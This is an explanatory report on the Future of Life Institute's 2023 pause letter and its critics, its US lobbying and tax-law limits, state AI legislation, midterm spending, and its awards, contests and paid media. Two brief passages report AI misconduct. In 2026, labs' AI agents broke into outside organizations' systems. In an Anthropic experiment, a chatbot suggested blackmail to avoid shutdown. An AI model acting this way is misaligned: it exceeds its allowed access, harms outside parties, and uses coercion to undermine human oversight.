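Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The first source in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Three of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected publicly. Bender wrote that the risks they had described were "never about 'too powerful AI'" but about concentrated power, discrimination, polluted information and wasted energy. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the paper's authors agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

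Tegmark replied that to cite someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". Even by that standard the citation was weak, because the sentence concerned the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence" and the cited paper discussed the much less capable language models of 2020. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut made a similar complaint, because her cited research argued that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter.

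FLI answered that people can work on present and future harms together. Its policy paper supports this, since it begins with misinformation and discrimination, and audits or liability would help people already harmed by existing systems. But the pause would have done little for them. Gebru pointed out that FLI wanted to stop GPT-4's successors without addressing GPT-4's many problems.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued that exaggerating what models can do would lead companies to lock them down, making it harder for outsiders to find their faults. FLI wanted outside audits rather than secrecy, but a company can easily accept the argument that its product is dangerously powerful and ignore the demand for audits.

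### Enforcement, China and commercial rivals

Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested a limit on the computation used in training, the measure that the EU later adopted for its strictest rules on models. OpenAI had not published this figure for GPT-4, so FLI had to rely on an outside estimate that GPT-4 had used about eight times as much computation as the next-largest model.

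A verifiable pause would also have needed someone to check that companies were complying. The data center monitoring and chip alerts in FLI's policy paper might have done this, but governments could hardly have built them within six months. In 2023 a pause would have depended on the companies trusting one another, and FLI's complaint was that competition had left them with too little trust.

FLI's favorite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted risky experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence about companies that were already selling a product to millions of people and feared losing those customers to a competitor.

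Others objected that a pause would help China. FLI answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody benefits from building an uncontrollable system. Tegmark said technology lobbyists had "overhyped" the US-China problem, and that China's government had restricted its own companies more than the US government had. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Aguirre cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow the release of AI.

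The reply about catching up works for a pause of exactly six months, but not for one that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe. Aguirre's example shows that China controlled which products reached the public, but a government could do that and still let its companies or army train larger models in private. FLI noted in its own policy paper that Chinese companies had evaded existing American export controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.

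Some people suspected that Musk wanted to slow a competitor. He had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, and he was now asking it to stop. He had also just founded his own AI company, xAI, when the letter came out but had not yet announced it, according to AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said the letter was "not about one company".

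The pause would have applied to Musk's company too, but a limit set at GPT-4 would not have constrained a new company for some time, while it would have immediately stopped OpenAI from training a successor. Mostaque, whose company also competed with OpenAI, stood to gain in the same way. There is no evidence that FLI wrote the terms to help either man, and most of the academic signers had no such interest. But Musk's signature, which helped make the letter famous, also brought suspicion on FLI.

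### What changed afterwards

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company did not present this as a pause. One signer told Struckman and Kupiec he thought the companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted it was impossible to know. Tegmark blamed competition for the lack of a pause but still considered the letter a success, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*.

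The letter's clearest effect was on press coverage. *FLI open letter*, an online discussion, lists reports within days from the *New York Times*, the BBC, the *Washington Post* and the main American television networks. The letter's effect on governments is less certain (see table).

| Date in 2023 | Event | Evidence of a link to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | UNESCO urged governments to adopt its AI ethics framework | Direct, but from FLI, which says UNESCO used the letter to press them |
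| Late March | The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked US regulators to stop new GPT releases | Its president signed the letter, and the request came the same week |
| By mid-April | Three international standards bodies offered to help with AI safety standards | Direct: they were responding to the letter |
| May | Altman and other AI leaders signed a statement on extinction risk | Indirect: another organization wrote it |
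| July | AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Axios credits the letter, without measuring its effect |
| November | The United Kingdom held a summit on advanced AI | None beyond timing |

In May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask developers to stop building it. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that many leading figures who had not signed FLI's letter signed this one. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that FLI's signers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the May signatures suggest that the demand for a pause did put the industry's leaders off.

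The letter's wider influence is hard to separate from ChatGPT's, because politicians would have faced questions about AI even without the letter. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The letter's footnotes contradict this, as they cite earlier interviews in which Altman admitted to being a little scared of AI and the head of DeepMind urged caution. European lawmakers had also been arguing about general-purpose models for more than a year when the letter appeared.

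Tegmark pointed to Senate hearings and opinion polls as signs of the letter's success, and a Senate forum on AI followed in October. He cited one September poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A single poll taken six months after the letter cannot show that it changed anyone's mind. Showing that would require asking similar people the same question shortly before and after publication, and neither Tegmark nor Axios offered such a comparison. The letter may have affected the polls in another way, by turning a vague worry into a proposal that pollsters could ask about.

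OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work in 2026, but for other reasons, after their own AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems. Each company restricted only its own training and testing, without the common limit or outside verification that FLI had wanted. That same year, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The request, which Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed, did not call for an immediate pause.

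## Lobbying Congress and the US states

In its 2023 letter, FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. In the United States, a binding moratorium would normally have to come from Congress or the state legislatures. A 501(c)(3) charity such as FLI may lobby legislators, but tax law limits how much it can spend on lobbying, and FLI's budget has grown much faster than that limit.

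### What counts as lobbying

*Direct lobbying* means contacting legislators or their staff about specific legislation and expressing a view on it. Contacting other officials who help write a law also counts if the main purpose is to influence the legislation. *Grassroots lobbying* tries to influence legislation through the public. A message counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a side and encourages people to act, for example by giving a senator's telephone number or naming a senator as undecided. These definitions come from the federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, published online in the eCFR.

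The table applies these rules to some invented examples.

| What FLI might do | How the rules would normally treat it |
|---|---|
| Ask a senator to vote against a bill | Direct lobbying |
| Send a committee testimony opposing a bill, on its own initiative | Direct lobbying |
| Answer a committee's written request for technical advice | Not lobbying |
| Publish an article that opposes a bill and tells readers to call their senators | Grassroots lobbying |
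| Publish the same article without asking readers to do anything | Not lobbying |
| Warn the public that AI chatbots can harm children, without mentioning a law | Not lobbying |
| Advise a state agency on rules to carry out a law already in force | Not lobbying |

A charity can therefore spend heavily on changing public opinion without lobbying in the legal sense. One example in the regulation is a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators, saying "I support a drug-free America". This is not lobbying, because the slogan does not refer to a particular bill or proposal. A call to keep AI under human control would probably not count as lobbying either. A demand to ban superintelligence is more likely to count, because it describes a law that FLI wants, and the rules can cover a specific proposal not yet introduced. The rules are also stricter about some paid mass advertising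 on highly publicized bills.

If a charity publishes a report that takes a side on a bill and later sends it out with a call to write to senators, the report itself can become grassroots lobbying. The charity may then have to count what it spent on the report in the previous six months toward its lobbying limit, if lobbying was its main reason for preparing the report.

### The spending limit

By default, a charity must not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a standard with no fixed dollar amount. A charity that loses its tax exemption for breaking this rule owes a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying expenses, according to the IRS, the US tax agency. Managers who approved the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption may owe another 5%.

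Most charities can choose a clearer spending test under section 501(h) of the tax code. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* says that only churches and private foundations cannot use it. FLI can, since it avoids private-foundation status by supporting another charity. The test allows a charity to spend on lobbying:

- 20% of its first $500,000 of spending on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
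- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total allowance of $1 million

A charity's first $1.5 million of spending gives it a lobbying allowance of $225,000. The allowance then grows by 5% of further spending, reaching the $1 million maximum when the charity spends $17 million. Grassroots lobbying may use only a quarter of the allowance (Political Law Briefing, 2026), or at most $250,000. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption.

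The next table shows how much FLI could spend on lobbying under the test if all of its spending counted as charitable. The spending figures for 2020 to 2024 come from ProPublica, and the 2025 figure from FLI's audit.

| Year | Spending | Lobbying limit | Limit as a share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.47 million | $94,000 | 20% | $23,000 |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $966,000 | 5.9% | $241,000 |
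| 2024 | $17.4 million | $1 million | 5.7% | $250,000 |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $1 million | 2.2% | $250,000 |

From 2020 to 2025, FLI's lobbying limit rose about elevenfold, far less than its spending. Extra money no longer lets FLI lobby more, but FLI can still spend it on research, grants and general advertising, which helps to explain why its public campaigns grew so large. Its media and outreach spending in 2025 was about 23 times what the test would have allowed for grassroots lobbying.

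A charity reports on Schedule C of its Form 990 whether it has chosen the spending test. ProPublica's summary of FLI's returns omits that schedule, so it does not show whether FLI uses the test. FLI would have good reason to use it, since the alternative is a vague standard with serious penalties.

A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without a cap, take some part in election campaigns, and keep its donors' names private. Future of Life Action and Research, an FLI affiliate, may be one. Longterm Wiki recorded it as a 501(c)(4) arm, but the wiki found in a March 2026 check that the cited source did not support the claim.

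Such an affiliate could not use FLI's existing wealth for unlimited lobbying. Under tax rules, a charity's unrestricted gift to an advocacy group can count toward the charity's own lobbying limit. Lightcone's endowment is also charitable money. To lobby on a much larger scale, the affiliate would need new donors willing to give up the tax deduction.

### Lobbyists in Washington

FLI had federal lobbyists long before it ran mass campaigns. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists eight bills from an early engagement, beginning with the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, and ending with a science spending bill for 2024. They include versions of the United States Innovation and Competition Act and several bills to fund the Commerce Department and federal science agencies. One entry is titled the Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022, but Congress used that bill's number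 for the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded semiconductor factories and research.

These bills mostly set government spending on technology, which gave FLI a chance to seek money for safety research and standards. The filings do not show what it requested in each bill. FLI's three lobbyists had all worked for members of Congress. Liz Albertine had been chief of staff to Rosa DeLauro, who led the House Appropriations Committee for part of this period, and Tony Samp had advised Senator Martin Heinrich.

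FLI later hired Dentons, the law firm that had answered Expo's questions about the Nya Dagbladet grant. A separate ProPublica entry, which appears to cover this engagement, lists the subject as "advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues". That description doesn't name the bills FLI supported or opposed.

| Firm | Period | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named in ProPublica's entry | About 2021 to 2023, judging by the bills | Science funding, technology and competition | Not shown |
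| Dentons US | At least early 2025 to March 2026 | AI policy | About $450,000 |
| BG Advocacy, Los Angeles | From February 2026 | Not shown | Not shown |

The Dentons figure comes from Congress.wiki, a site that compiles disclosure filings. It lists five quarterly reports, which seem to run from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. If those five reports account for the whole sum, FLI paid an average of $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 a year. FLI has almost certainly spent more on lobbyists in total, because the figure does not appear to include the earlier engagement. Dentons may also have started in 2024, since ProPublica's entry begins with a registration and a third-quarter report.

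At that rate, FLI's spending was typical for an AI governance organization. These groups usually spend in the low six figures or less on federal lobbying, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*. Microsoft spent $10.1 million in 2025, about 28 times FLI's estimated annual rate, although that also covered lobbying on many other subjects.

FLI was also competing with many other lobbyists for attention. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people, including a few who worked for FLI, who lobbied on AI in 2025. They made up about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and their number had grown 168% in three years.

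### The Senate forum and the deepfake campaign

In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited FLI to give selected senators its views on AI regulation, access that a small charity could not normally expect. The Senate's AI working group published a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended much more public spending on AI research and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. The audits, national agency and developer liability that FLI's 2023 policy paper proposed did not become federal law as a result.

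FLI next campaigned against deepfakes, a harm that voters could easily recognize. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, including sexual images of real people. FLI's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes as a coalition with Control AI, Encode and the National Organization for Women, a feminist group. The campaign aimed to make everyone in the deepfake "supply chain" liable, which could include the companies that build and distribute the tools as well as the person who makes a fake.

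Suppose a student uses an app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. A law against publishing such pictures punishes the student, if the police can identify them. Supply-chain liability would also give the app's owner, and perhaps the developer of the underlying model, a reason to block the request. In Brussels, FLI had made the same argument about model developers. It is hard to decide how far up the supply chain liability should extend, because a general image model has many lawful uses and its developer may not know who is using it.

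In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. The act did not create the wider liability for developers that FLI wanted. It had many other supporters, including victims and their families, so its passage is weak evidence of FLI's influence.

### California and New York

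State legislatures offered FLI a better chance of binding rules. Its main US effort in 2024 was supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose violations caused serious harm.

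These provisions resembled FLI's demands after the pause letter, particularly the outside audits it had failed to secure in the EU act. Other organizations sponsored the bill, and FLI supported it. The annual report emphasizes the breadth of the coalition, which included AI experts, labor unions and well-known artists, but it does not explain how much of FLI's own work was testimony, private lobbying or publicity. Federal disclosures do not show this either, because they do not cover state lobbying. For tax purposes, however, FLI's spending on lobbying in Sacramento counted toward the same limit as its spending on lobbying in Washington.

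The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a fair criticism of computing thresholds, but the second is less convincing for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid is dangerous whatever its developer intended.

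In its report for 2024, FLI said it was "only a matter of time" before a similar effort succeeded. This proved partly right in 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's new law. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the state assembly.

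The act fits FLI's general aims, but FLI's role in the New York campaign is poorly documented. The annual report that describes SB 1047 as FLI's main US effort covers the year before New York's vote. The available evidence does not show that FLI helped pass the act.

### The fight over preemption

Laws in California and New York gave AI companies a reason to seek preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states that kept regulating AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

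FLI opposed preemption, which would have prevented it from pursuing regulation through the states. FLI claims in its annual report that its deepfake campaign was "instrumental" in supporting both SB 1047 and the Senate opposition to preemption. The link to preemption is plausible, because a ban on enforcing state AI laws could have endangered state laws against deepfakes, which gave women's groups and child safety advocates a reason to join the dispute. FLI does not name a senator whose vote its coalition changed.

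Many others opposed the clause too, including attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter, but abandoned it over concerns about children and artists. Cruz voted to remove the clause after the deal collapsed, so the Senate was less united than the final count suggests.

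After the defeat, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to prepare a national framework for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed the courts or Congress. In the 2026 congressional elections, some industry leaders supported candidates who wanted a single national approach.

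### Florida and child safety

FLI's most concrete partnership with a state government began in March 2026, when Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training curriculum for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI. Both concerned dangerous AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners.

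DeSantis had opposed federal preemption. In a widely reported 2024 case, a Florida mother had sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself.

The partnership shows why child safety is a useful opening for an organization whose main concern is superintelligence. Legislators can worry about a chatbot that encourages children to harm themselves without accepting a forecast about future machines. The issue also appeals to conservatives who might otherwise oppose regulation. In his December order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, so these laws had some protection even from the main supporters of preemption.

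FLI's work in Florida also let it influence policy without lobbying as tax law defines it. Training counselors and designing a form do not involve urging anyone to pass a particular law, so that work would not normally count toward the lobbying limit. The reports could later help legislators decide whether a law is necessary, although voluntary reports cannot show how common a harm is.

But success on child safety may not lead to the laws FLI most wants. Age checks or rules for companion chatbots would leave companies free to train more powerful models. Congress could also pass a law that protects children but overrides broader state rules, which would give many of FLI's allies what they want and leave FLI worse off.

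### The case against state regulation

Trump argued in his order that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and hold back American companies in a global race. Some of the industry's most active political donors make a similar case through Leading the Future, a political committee they fund. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wants a national framework that creates American jobs and beats China, and that this could protect consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

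This argument is strongest when states impose conflicting duties on the same product. Google can hire lawyers in every state more easily than a small company can. A cautious rule in a large state such as California might also delay a product across the country, so people elsewhere would be affected by legislators they did not elect.

This argument is weaker against SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also supports passing one good national law, whereas the 2025 clause would have blocked state rules without replacing them. Hunt's point about China holds only if the proposed rules would slow American companies enough to matter. Having to publish a safety plan probably would not slow them that much, but a lengthy approval process might.

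FLI responds that competition is part of the danger. In its report for 2024, it argued that pressure for profit pushes companies to cut corners when nobody oversees them. Its policy director, Mark Brakel, said of voluntary commitments that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". On China, FLI has argued since the pause letter that no country benefits from an AI system it cannot control.

That reply depends on companies being close to building such a system. If they are, being first is worth much less than the industry claims, but if they are not, strict rules may give up economic and military advantages to prevent a distant danger. FLI and its critics disagree mainly about how close companies are, and better drafting of state laws would not resolve that.

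### Money in the 2026 midterms

A 501(c)(3) charity may do a small amount of lobbying but may not support or oppose candidates at all, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022). A 501(c)(4) affiliate could legally spend some money on elections, and FLI's directors could give their own money as private citizens, subject to the ordinary election rules.

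There is no evidence so far that FLI or its affiliates put money into the midterms. Other groups spent heavily, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Backers of the super PAC Leading the Future include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, supports stricter AI rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

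Sledge (2026) reported in *The Intercept* article *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future attacked him over his past work for the data company Palantir. Before the general election, the AI groups largely stayed out of close races and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested ones. Sledge's sources attributed this to public anger about data centers and AI.

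The Public First network's aims overlap with FLI's, but its spending should not be counted as FLI's. Anthropic, whose money FLI refuses, gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4) group, on condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections.

Public First Action had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs without revealing who provided it, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The donors Transformer identified were Anthropic and six individuals who had given directly to the super PACs. The article does not link FLI to the undisclosed money, but only Public First Action or the donors could rule out a contribution from an FLI affiliate.

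## Awards, podcasts and contests

Prizes, podcasts and contests rarely count toward FLI's lobbying limit. FLI uses them to influence whom people admire and what kind of future they expect. It began this work in 2017 with an award for people who had averted disasters. Since 2025 it has also paid online creators to make content about the dangers of AI.

### The Future of Life Award

The first award went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy was dropping depth charges near his submarine. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear weapon. Another senior officer agreed. According to Mental Floss' *Russian Submarine Officer Who May Have Averted Nuclear War Will Be Awarded*, Arkhipov, who held the same rank as the captain, explained that the charges were off target and were a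 signal to surface. He refused to approve the launch, and the captain could not fire without his consent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017), Tegmark gave Arkhipov's daughter and grandson $50,000 at a ceremony in London and called him "arguably the most important person in modern history". His daughter said he had never considered his actions heroic.

Tegmark's praise assumes that one nuclear shot at sea would have led to a general war. That is plausible, but nobody can test it.

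The Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* page lists the later winners.

| Year | Winners | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Overrode a false Soviet warning of a nuclear attack |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigned for the 1972 convention against biological weapons |
| 2020 | William Foege, Viktor Zhdanov | Helped to eradicate smallpox |
| 2021 | Stephen Andersen, Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon | Helped to protect the ozone layer |
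| 2022 | John Birks, Paul Crutzen, Jeannie Peterson, Alan Robock, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Brian Toon, Richard Turco | Discovered nuclear winter or made it widely known |
| 2023 | Edward Hume, Lawrence Lasker, Nicholas Meyer, Walter F. Parkes, Brandon Stoddard | Made two Cold War films that warned of nuclear war |
| 2024 | Batya Friedman, James H. Moor, Steve Omohundro | Laid the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety |

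Tallinn pays $50,000 to each winner or their family. The prizes for all 24 winners come to $1.2 million, none of it from FLI's endowment. FLI also offers $3,000 to anyone who nominates a winner. As of August 2026 it had not listed an award for 2025.

FLI now describes the Future of Life Award more broadly than it once did. In *Dr Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (2019), it said the prize was for a heroic act "done despite personal risk and without being rewarded at the time". It wanted to set a precedent that later generations reward the people who protected them. The current description leaves out personal risk and asks only that the winners received little recognition at the time. Even that fits Sagan only loosely, because he was already one of the world's most famous scientists when he began warning about nuclear winter.

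Arkhipov and Petrov each prevented a possible disaster by refusing to go along with a procedure. Most of the later winners did research, persuaded governments or told stories, which is much closer to FLI's own work. The encouraging lesson of their cases is that scientists can recognize a global danger early, that the public will listen, and that governments can then agree to act. But FLI does not give awards to people whose warnings proved wrong or whose treaties failed, so the list of winners cannot show how often such efforts work.

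The award has also supported FLI's campaigns. At the ceremony for Petrov, one participant said it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop as algorithms take over more decisions, according to FLI's *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*. FLI makes the same argument about autonomous weapons. It presented the nuclear winter awards in New York while governments were meeting to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Future of Life Institute (2022) said it hoped the award would refocus public debate on nuclear winter.

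In May 2026 FLI was a partner in a Washington gala where the Federation of American Scientists (2026) presented its AI Impact Awards to advocates, industry experts and policymakers. An award to someone who works on AI policy can recognize past work and also build a useful relationship. FLI's own award was much less able to do that when it went to the families of Soviet officers.

### The podcast

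Guests on FLI's interview podcast have included the philosopher David Chalmers and FLI staff. Lucas Perry hosted it until 2022, when he announced his departure in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*. The podcast was still running in October 2026, when FLI released *Delisted*, an episode with Michael Patrick Clarkson about a film on "AI-powered social erasure".

In 2021 FLI made special podcast episodes about the ozone layer to accompany that year's award. A few episodes are too small a sample to show how far the podcast has shifted its focus from other risks toward AI, but FLI's wider work has clearly moved toward AI. In October 2026 its website still listed biotechnology and nuclear weapons as focus areas, but all four recent projects it featured were about AI.

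FLI's newsletter gives a better idea of how many people follow its work. FLI says the newsletter had more than 43,000 subscribers in 2024 and now has more than 70,000. That is a respectable audience for a policy newsletter but small for an organization that wants to change public opinion.

### From hopeful futures to warnings

FLI has held three large creative contests since 2022.

| Contest | Task | Prizes | Entries |
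|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | Design a hopeful future with AGI | Up to $70,000 in the published breakdown | 144 teams |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Explain superintelligence and its risks | $70,000 | More than 180 |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Spread the ideas of an essay by Aguirre | More than $100,000 advertised | – |

The worldbuilding contest was the most demanding. Entrants had to describe the world in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future is "looking bright". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, each team had to submit a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a set of questions, and an original work in another medium, such as a picture, a video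 or a piece of music. The questions included how the world had kept AGI safe and how it had avoided an AI arms race.

FLI advertised more than $100,000 in prizes for its Worldbuilding Contest, but *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* lists no more than $70,000, including a first prize of $20,000 and two second prizes of $10,000. The contest attracted 352 people from 44 countries.

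Mako Yass won first prize in FLI's worldbuilding contest for "To Light", a world in which tests reveal an AI system's true intentions before anyone releases it. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a joint team from CSER and another Cambridge research center shared second place. Their world, "Core Central", has a single central AGI system and eventually moves beyond nation states.

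FLI said it wanted to encourage people to think more positively about the future. It also hoped to find new collaborators and policy ideas, and said a similar event in 2019 had led to several of its policy projects. Its last aim was to improve its own messages. FLI warned that a vivid picture of disaster can make people react to the possibility of a bad outcome, however unlikely, and turn against a technology altogether. Pairing warnings with a believable good future might prevent that, but FLI thought too few people were imagining one.

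Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the ground rules. They thought a stable world five years after AGI was implausible, because they expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence or to upset the balance of power. One of the designers replied that rapid change was not guaranteed, and that they had deliberately kept the rest of the world fairly similar to the present because they wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting".

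Another reader compared the contest to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about covid-19. He argued that writers would imagine a milder virus and better vaccines, and that policies based on those stories would fail because nobody can choose how infectious a virus is. He advised FLI to have entrants start from realistic conditions and show which actions led to a good result.

This is a serious objection to using the entries as a source of policy, but it matters much less if the aim is to give people some hope. At least one winner, who took a third prize for "Hall of Mirrors", had similar doubts. He told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as in his story and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

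He said this on *Imagine A World*, a 2023 podcast series hosted by Guillaume Riesen about the eight top entries. FLI said it did not endorse any of the worlds and wanted listeners to discuss which futures they would like. On FLI's page at the podcast host Zencastr, the episode on the first-prize entry had 78 plays and the one on "Core Central" had 33. These counts exclude Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, where the audience may have been much larger.

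The later contests gave entrants less freedom. Superintelligence Imagined, which ran from May to August 2024, asked for creative educational material on superintelligence and its risks. Nine judges awarded a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* page. In 2025 entrants could submit videos, games, writing or policy proposals, but had to engage with the main ideas of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre. Aguirre and his FLI colleagues judged the entries. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* page says the aim was to bring the essay's ideas to more people and motivate "action in the real world".

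FLI asked the public for ideas in its 2022 contest and could have learned something it did not already believe. By 2025 it was asking the public to spread FLI's own ideas. That year's contest was mainly a way to produce persuasive material cheaply, since even entrants who won nothing made videos and games at their own expense.

FLI also pays professionals to tell stories about AI. In 2026 it recommended a $250,000 grant for the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media.

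### Paying online creators

FLI launched its Digital Media Accelerator in 2025 to fund people who already have an audience on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Substack, preferably those who will keep covering AI. By April 2026 the program had supported 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). That is $1.2 million a year, as much as all the Future of Life Award prizes from 2017 to 2024 combined. It is also about a fifth of what FLI spent on media and outreach in 2025, and far less than the $8 million advertising campaign described in *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026).

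Popular creators appeal to FLI because they already have viewers, whereas an advocacy group usually has to find them. ControlAI, a British group that worked with FLI on deepfakes, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid a creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow had 1.8 million. The newspaper did not give comparable figures for FLI's projects.

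View counts do not measure whether a video changed anyone's mind. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its possible concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, still said after the sponsored episode that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His remark suggests that he stayed independent of the sponsor, but also that the sponsorship did not persuade him.

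Alarming content also gets more attention on online platforms. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

In 2022 FLI worried about the effect of vivid depictions of disaster. In September 2026 it told accelerator applicants that it was prioritizing videos and other content on three topics, only the first of which includes anything hopeful: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to choose a more pro-human path, harm from advanced AI, and scenarios in which people lose control of it.

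### Journalism, advocacy and disclosure

FLI's support for journalism has caused more controversy than its payments to creators. It is one of several funders of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. The story mentioned FLI. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then added a note disclosing the connection.

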